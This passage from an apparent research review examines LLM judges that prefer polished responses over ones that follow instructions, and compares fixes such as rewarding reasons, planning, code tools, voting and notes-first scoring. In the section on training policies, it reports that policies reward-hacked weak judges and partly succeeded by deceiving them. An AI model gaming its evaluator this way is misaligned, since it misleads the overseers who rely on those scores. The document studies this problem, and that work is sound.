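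The other Wang team compared the vocabulary of its two judges. The outcome-only judge more often used words that describe polish, such as "comprehensive", "clear", "engaging" and "detailed", while the judge trained on human critiques more often used "incorrect", "unrelated" and "asked".

This is some of the best evidence for the advocacy prediction in RL-trained judges. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the outcome-only judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. A more mundane explanation is that checking takes effort and one-sided praise earns the same reward. In that case, the judge may still compare the responses internally but have stopped writing the comparison down.

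#### Reasons without a human reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that a judge's reasons can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while resting on false claims. They therefore score reasons without a reference, using models to check whether the responses support each claim, whether the claims cover the important differences, and whether the verdict follows from the claims. They then train the judge to prefer better-justified verdicts, even when every sampled verdict is correct.

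The resulting judges also matched human points better, although their training used no human points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the score rose from 0.206 before training to 0.262. It reached only 0.221 when the researchers left out the comparisons between correct verdicts.

Sun and colleagues also ran a test much like those proposed for telling the three failures apart. They edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed with it. The share of cases in which the reasons changed rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen judge. A judge that gives the same reasons for its preferred response regardless of the edit would fail this test. But the researchers caution that their results don't establish that the reasons reflect how the model decided.

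### Better verdicts, on other kinds of pair

Rewarding reasons also improved accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with the hybrid reward and with the outcome reward alone, keeping everything else the same.

| Model | Benchmark | Outcome only (%) | Hybrid reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
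| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Sun and colleagues report gains of about 3 to 4 points over outcome-only training on the same two benchmarks. The bonus that Wang, Wang and colleagues used raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven of their test sets, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.3% on HREF, the test set closest to instruction-following, which consists of general instructions with human preference labels.

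Neither RM-Bench nor JudgeBench isolates responses that break instructions. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style. In both benchmarks, the worse response in a pair generally gets something wrong. A judge could become much better at finding false statements without becoming any better at noticing a missed word limit.

RM-Bench is relevant to polish because it varies style. In *RightDiff*, outcome-only training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%, but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%. When training also rewarded its reasons, the judge scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. We would expect this pattern if outcome-only training taught the judge to rely on surface cues, which usually help on ordinary pairs but mislead when the more polished response is worse.

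That judge also scored 82.6% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, but only 89.4% on ordinary chat, where most other trained judges of its size scored between 90% and 97%. In its training examples, length and formatting don't matter unless the user asked for them, but failing to meet an explicit constraint does. LLMBar's labels follow a similar standard. However, the study doesn't give Chat Hard results for the outcome-only version. The low score on ordinary chat also suggests that the judge may have partly learnt to discount polish in general.

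### Training other models against these judges

Developers often use a judge to train another model, called the policy, to write responses that the judge scores highly. This is a harder test of the judge than a fixed set of response pairs, because if the judge overrates polish, the policy can learn to exploit that over thousands of attempts.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with a strong reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

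Training policies against judges without reasoning led to reward hacking. The policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving under the gold standard.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
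| 14B, no reasoning, with a gold-standard rubric | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | High gold-standard scores |

The agreement scores, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, didn't predict these results. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, but a 4B judge didn't, even though its agreement was lower than that of either 14B judge. As with o3 and o3-mini, judges that give similar verdicts on a fixed test can reach them in very different ways.

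The judges in the last two rows first learnt to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, which mostly fixed badly formatted outputs. Reasoning judges trained without the imitation step failed much as the others had, so access to the gold standard's reasoning during training was essential. This fits the evidence that judges don't learn what to check from labels alone.

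The amount of reasoning mattered too. The researchers trained three 8B judges on traces that the gold standard generated at low, medium and high effort. The judges' own reasoning averaged 43 tokens, 200 tokens and 982 tokens, respectively. Reward hacking was worse in policies trained against the low-effort judge than in those trained against the medium-effort one. On average, the high-effort judge produced stronger policies than either.

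However, the successful policies did well partly by producing outputs that deceived the judges. A small judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning probably copies its blind spots as well, so a policy that exploits them will score highly with both judges. High gold-standard scores therefore don't show that these policies followed instructions better.

Checking constraints with a program avoids this problem, and Lai and colleagues included such a test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against several judges. The resulting policies' average performance correlated strongly with how often the judge was right for sound reasons (0.95 on HelpSteer3) and only weakly with how often it was right, whatever its reasons (0.37). These correlations come from a handful of judges, and the average covers maths, code and chat as well as instruction-following.

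The instruction-following part looks different. The table shows results on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers, and on IFBench, where programs check whether answers meet precise constraints.

| Judge used to train the policy | Arena-Hard v2 (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| 8B, outcome only | 53.1 | 30.3 |
| 8B, reasons rewarded | 59.5 | 26.9 |
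| 14B, outcome only | 55.9 | 31.6 |
| 14B, reasons rewarded | 60.2 | 31.6 |

Rewarding the judge's reasons produced policies that another judge rated more highly, but these policies met checkable constraints no more often, and in the 8B case less often. Lai and colleagues' reference explanations describe why one response was better, and in most pairs the reason wasn't a missed constraint. A judge trained on them may have learnt to give sound reasons about accuracy or empathy without learning to check constraints that require counting.

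## Procedures that make a judge put the instruction first

Rewarding better reasons didn't reliably make judges check countable constraints. Developers can also change the procedure a judge follows by adding a prompt rule, a planning step, a counting program, or repeated votes. Each mainly helps with one part of judging. For example, code that counts the sentences in the lift notice doesn't help a judge that has already counted them and still picks the longer notice.

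### Telling the judge what comes first

The simplest procedure is to add a few lines of text to the judge's prompt. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three rules. It should first check whether a response honestly and precisely carries out the instruction, and only then consider helpfulness, accuracy and detail. It should mark down a response that contains more or less than the instruction requires. It should ignore the order in which the responses appear.

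| LLMBar subset | Without rules (%) | With rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| GPTInst | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| GPTOut | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Manual | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| Average of the four | 73.1 | 80.8 |

If every pair counts equally, the gain is larger, from about 71% to 81%, because Neighbor is the biggest subset and improved most. In Neighbor, the responses that don't follow the instruction are usually better written. GPT-4 probably already detected many of these mismatches but gave them too little weight without the rules, although the rules may also have helped it detect more of them.

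The rule against extra material complicates this because the shorter response is right in about 80% of the adversarial pairs, so a judge that took the rule as a reason to distrust length would also improve. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the rules one at a time. The rules did no visible harm on the Natural set, where accuracy rose from 93.5% to 95.5%.

Rules that tell the judge to put the instruction first didn't help ChatGPT, whose score on the adversarial pairs went from 32.0% to 30.6%. Such rules can't do much for a judge that doesn't notice when a response breaks the instruction. The way these pairs were filtered also made the test especially hard for ChatGPT.

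### Having the judge write its own questions

Zeng and colleagues also tried to help GPT-4 find the requirements. Before receiving the responses, GPT-4 wrote up to three questions about the instruction, starting with the most important. When the instruction was to give three tips on staying healthy, the questions were whether the response gives exactly three tips, whether they are relevant and beneficial, and whether the response contains no further advice.

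Adding these questions to the rules raised the average from 80.8% to 82.0%. The score on Neighbor rose by 4.5 points, but the score on GPTOut fell by 4.3, or about two pairs. Having GPT-4 first write its own answer as a reference gave an average of 82.6%, and using both the questions and the reference gave 82.8%.

These gains are small, given that the judge has to generate text once or twice more for each instruction. LLMBar's requirements are mostly easy to find, so it isn't a good test of this step. The much larger gains from a supplied checklist came on instructions split between a system prompt and a user's message. A judge that writes its own questions before reading the polished response can still leave out a requirement, but it can't choose questions to suit that response.

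### Do reasoning judges follow the prompt more closely?

A rule or a plan only works if the judge follows it. In Huang and colleagues' single-dimension test, a second prompt named one dimension to judge on, and reasoning judges switched more often from the response that was better overall to the one that was better on that dimension. This suggests that they follow instructions more closely.

This reversal rate covers only the pairs where the judge first picked A. The last column below is this rate multiplied by the share of pairs where the judge first picked A. It shows the share of all pairs that the judge got right both times.

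| Non-reasoning model → reasoning model | Picks A overall (%) | Reversal rate (%) | Right both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 78.22 → 73.61 | 87.80 → 95.24 | 68.7 → 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 71.13 → 76.49 | 83.19 → 91.11 | 59.2 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct → Thinking | 72.78 → 78.14 | 95.67 → 97.44 | 69.6 → 76.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct → Thinking | 75.88 → 77.94 | 82.50 → 91.18 | 62.6 → 71.1 |

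Huang and colleagues report that reasoning judges repeatedly restate and check the evaluation prompt as they reason, and they attribute the higher reversal rates to this. But R1's advantage nearly disappears in the last column because it picked the better response less often to begin with.

The test has two weaknesses. B is always the right answer to the second prompt, so a judge that switched its answer whenever a prompt named a dimension would score 100%. The overall labels are also rough. In the paper's example, two responses to a request for a Facebook headline about a house in Seattle score 10 and 8 overall. Each total is the sum of five ratings, including complexity and verbosity, and the response that scored 10 got 0 for both helpfulness and correctness.

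Still, if a reasoning judge's trouble with polish comes partly from choosing its own criteria, giving it better ones should help.

### Planning before judging

PlanJudge, the method that Huang and colleagues built on this idea, has two stages. The judge first gets an evaluation plan, then compares the responses by following that plan step by step and nothing else. The researchers tried three sources for the plan:

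- They wrote it themselves, with a different plan for each type of problem.
- The judge wrote it from the user's instruction and a description of the evaluation domain, sometimes including a reference answer.
- They combined the two.

| Judge | Benchmark | No plan (%) | Hand-written (%) | Self-written (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | BiasBench | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
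| DeepSeek-R1 | BiasBench | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | BiasBench | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B | BiasBench | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLMBar | 76.49 | 78.99 | 79.94 | 86.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLMBar | 79.00 | 79.31 | 80.56 | 86.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | LLMBar | 67.71 | 66.77 | 71.16 | 75.55 |
| QwQ-32B | LLMBar | 79.31 | 79.31 | 82.76 | 83.07 |

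With the combined plan, R1's large deficit on BiasBench nearly disappears. V3 leads by one pair there and by two of 319 on LLMBar, which is effectively a tie. Long reasoning therefore gave the DeepSeek judge no advantage on these tests once it had a good plan. But QwQ-32B still beat Qwen2.5-32B by 24 pairs on LLMBar, so a plan doesn't replace reasoning for every model.

R1's results by subset are the best evidence that the plan fixes how a judge weighs criteria. With the combined plan, R1 judged 119 of the 134 Neighbor pairs correctly, up from 94 without it, while its total correct on the other three subsets fell by two. (The paper's table appears to swap the Neighbor and Manual columns in the rows for the combined plan, since a score such as 85.07% is possible with 134 pairs but not with 46.) Without a plan, R1 had also trailed V3 by the most on Neighbor. If R1 was noticing the mismatches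 there but giving them too little weight, a plan that ranks the criteria would correct that mistake.

The plan made all four judges worse on GPTOut, where the losing response looks right but is useless. QwQ-32B dropped the most, from 42 of 47 pairs correct to 35. A plan focused on explicit requirements may distract a judge from checking whether the answer is any good.

#### How far the plans fit the test

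The hand-written plans give the judge information it wouldn't normally have. The plan for RewardBench's ordinary Chat category describes the better response as comprehensive and detailed and the worse one as typically brief. The plan for Chat Hard warns that the worse response may misread the instruction or include irrelevant material. Both plans accurately describe how the labels tend to fall in their category, but outside a benchmark nobody tells the judge which category a pair belongs to.

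Huang and colleagues print these RewardBench plans but not the ones for BiasBench or LLMBar. The results give some reason to suspect that the unprinted plans closely fit their benchmarks. In BiasBench's knowledge category, all four judges got 7 of 12 right without a plan. With the combined plan, V3 and R1 got 11 and QwQ-32B got 10. Reordering the criteria shouldn't teach a model what an unusual sentence means, but a plan that included a reference answer or a hint about the kind of mistake to expect might.

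Chat Hard is a more direct check because most of its pairs come from LLMBar. The combined plan hardly changed the scores there. V3 went from 85.10% to 84.65% and R1 from 81.60% to 81.32%, while Qwen2.5-32B gained 0.8 points and QwQ-32B gained 1.9. On LLMBar, the same method added between 4 and 10 points. The printed Chat Hard plan calls for instruction adherence but also for professional formatting and thorough content, which are forms of polish. The two benchmarks' default prompts may differ too, but the size of the gain evidently depends on the plan's wording.

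The self-written plans are a better guide to what a developer could expect, though even they include the description of the domain. With these plans, R1 judged 5 more LLMBar pairs correctly, and each of the other judges got 11 more right. On BiasBench, both reasoning judges got 13 more pairs right, V3's score did not change, and Qwen2.5-32B got six fewer right. We would expect this difference on BiasBench if reasoning judges follow a plan more closely, but they also started with lower scores.

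The prompt for carrying out the plan includes an instruction not to let length influence the judgment. That instruction could explain some of the improvement, but not V3's improvement on BiasBench, because V3 gained nothing there when it used the same prompt with a plan it had written itself.

PlanJudge needs no training. Writing a plan from the instruction alone takes one extra generation, and a developer can reuse the plan for every response to that instruction. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, which introduced the EvalPlanner judge, also separates planning from evaluation, but does so through training. In the paper's account, earlier judges were flawed because they mixed the two.

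### Counting with a program

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the judge write a short Python program instead of giving it a rule or a plan, neither of which makes a language model better at counting. Their judge, TIR-Judge, reasons, writes code, reads the program's output, and continues until it reaches a verdict.

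In one example, the user asks for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and using the letter "o" at least 40 times. Response A complies, but Response B contains some lower-case words. TIR-Judge chose A after its program counted 58 capital O's in A and 60 in B and found that only A was entirely in capitals.

Qwen3-8B, the model that TIR-Judge started from, counted the O's by hand and got 23 for A and 20 for B. It also said both responses were all in capitals. It then preferred B, partly because B was "more detailed in content" and partly because B supposedly had more O's, which contradicted its own count. The detection error allowed the judge to argue for B on polish, and it added the false comparison to support that argument.

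Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples, including some 3,300 whose constraints a program can check. The reward is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9u),

where R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The value of u is 1 if the output has the right format and any code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 if not. A correct verdict with broken code therefore earns only a tenth of the full reward. One version of the judge, Distill, first imitates Gemini 2.5 Flash using code. The other, Zero, learns only from its own successful attempts.

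The table gives accuracy on PPE's IFEval pairs, which test checkable constraints, and on Chat Hard.

| Judge | PPE IFEval (%) | Chat Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with code, no training | 60.8 | 78.5 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 80.8 | 77.4 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 85.7 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code | 84.0 | 84.3 |

The gains of 22 and 27 points on the IFEval pairs are far larger than any J1 achieved on the same test. Qwen3-8B could hardly use the tool before it was trained, but Gemini could. The training pairs resemble the test pairs, which must explain part of the gain, but not all of it. When Xu and colleagues trained a judge on the same data with code switched off, it did worse on instruction-following and reasoning than the judge that could use code, and slightly better on chat and safety.

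The improvement also carried over to choosing responses. Qwen2.5-32B wrote several responses to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, and TIR-Judge-Zero 8B picked one for each prompt. Its pick met every constraint on 465 prompts, compared with 436 for RRM-7B, a judge that reasons only in text, and 425 for a single response.

On Chat Hard, both TIR-Judge versions did slightly worse than the model they started from. Most off-instruction responses there answer a different question, which a word count can't detect. TIR-Judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore style, tone and fluency unless they affect compliance, so the result also shows that such general instructions may achieve little.

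During training, the judge gets full credit on general helpfulness and safety prompts only if it doesn't use code, which discourages needless programs. But such a prompt can include a word limit, which this training could teach the judge not to check.

Training cost about $690 for Zero and $340 for Distill. Xu and colleagues found that the judge took no longer to run than comparable text-only judges, although a developer needs a secure environment for the code. The IFEval pairs do contain responses that break instructions, but nobody designed them to make the worse response more polished. They test whether a judge detects a broken instruction, but provide little evidence of how it weighs that failure against polish.

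### Taking several votes

Voting also helps with detection, but only when the judge's mistakes vary between runs. Wen and colleagues had two judges evaluate the same IF-RewardBench responses several times, took the majority verdict, and reported the results as Kendall correlations.

| Judge | Task | One run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | With checklist | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
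| GLM-4.6 | Without checklist | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| Qwen-3-32B | With checklist | 0.285 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.294 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Without checklist | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.158 |

GLM-4.6 ranked about 3 more pairs in every 100 correctly when it used a checklist and five votes, which took five times the computation. Adding more votes didn't improve the result further. Qwen-3-32B gained less than one pair in 100 with the checklist, probably because it missed the same broken instructions each time.

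The arithmetic shows why voting could backfire on polished responses. If a judge is right with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each independent vote has probability p of favoring the response that follows the instruction, a majority of five votes favors it with probability 0.84 when p = 0.7, but only 0.32 when p = 0.4. Voting therefore strengthens a weak tendency to spot the breach, but also a weak tendency to prefer the polished response. Wen and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect in their ranking results because they had removed pairs with large differences in style.

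### Writing down the evidence before the scores

A judge may prefer one response from the start and then find reasons for it, and none of these procedures deals with that directly. One remedy is to reward sound reasons during training. Tapwal and colleagues propose another, Proof-Before-Preference, which needs no training.

The judge first writes notes on each response's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passage that supports each note. It may not give a score or a verdict yet. Once the notes are final, the judge uses only them to score each response from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The verdict comes from adding up the scores, normally with equal weights.

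The researchers compared this with two other prompts. One asks for a verdict and a brief explanation, and the other also lists the four criteria. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's verdicts on 1,000 pairs of nearly equal summaries, in the order ties / first summary / second summary.

| Procedure | No labels | First labelled "LLM" |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 |
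| With listed criteria | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 |

Most of these pairs are close to ties, so the judge's frequent ties are appropriate. But they don't fully explain its steadiness. The prompt with listed criteria also produced mostly ties without labels, but adding labels broke most of them, while the ties held under Proof-Before-Preference.

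The other four judges, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern. When the researchers corrected a set of false labels, judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the simple prompt and 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Under Proof-Before-Preference, padding a summary or giving it a more confident tone moved at most 2% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% under the simple prompt. The share of explanations that praised a padded summary in matching terms was 30% to 55% under the simple prompt and 15% to 26% under Proof-Before-Preference.

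This evidence about polish is encouraging, but Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries, and in the padding test neither summary broke an instruction. When only one response breaks an instruction, a tie is the wrong verdict, so a judge that ties this readily might lose accuracy. The researchers also didn't measure the cost of the extra steps or report how much the results vary between runs.

The four criteria don't include compliance with the instruction. Suppose a judge gives the short lift notice 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness, 5 for conciseness and 4 for fluency, and gives the long one 5, 5, 3 and 5. The long notice wins 18 to 17. Every score could be accurate even though the judge never considered the two-sentence limit.

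Adding compliance as a fifth criterion with equal weight might not be enough, since the other four could still outweigh it. A developer could instead have the judge score compliance separately and use the other scores only to break ties, which would build Zeng and colleagues' first rule into the scoring. Tapwal and colleagues didn't test such a version. It would still depend on accurate notes, and the judge reads both responses before writing them. If the judge already prefers the long notice and wrongly records that the notice has two sentences, making the notes final would keep that error.
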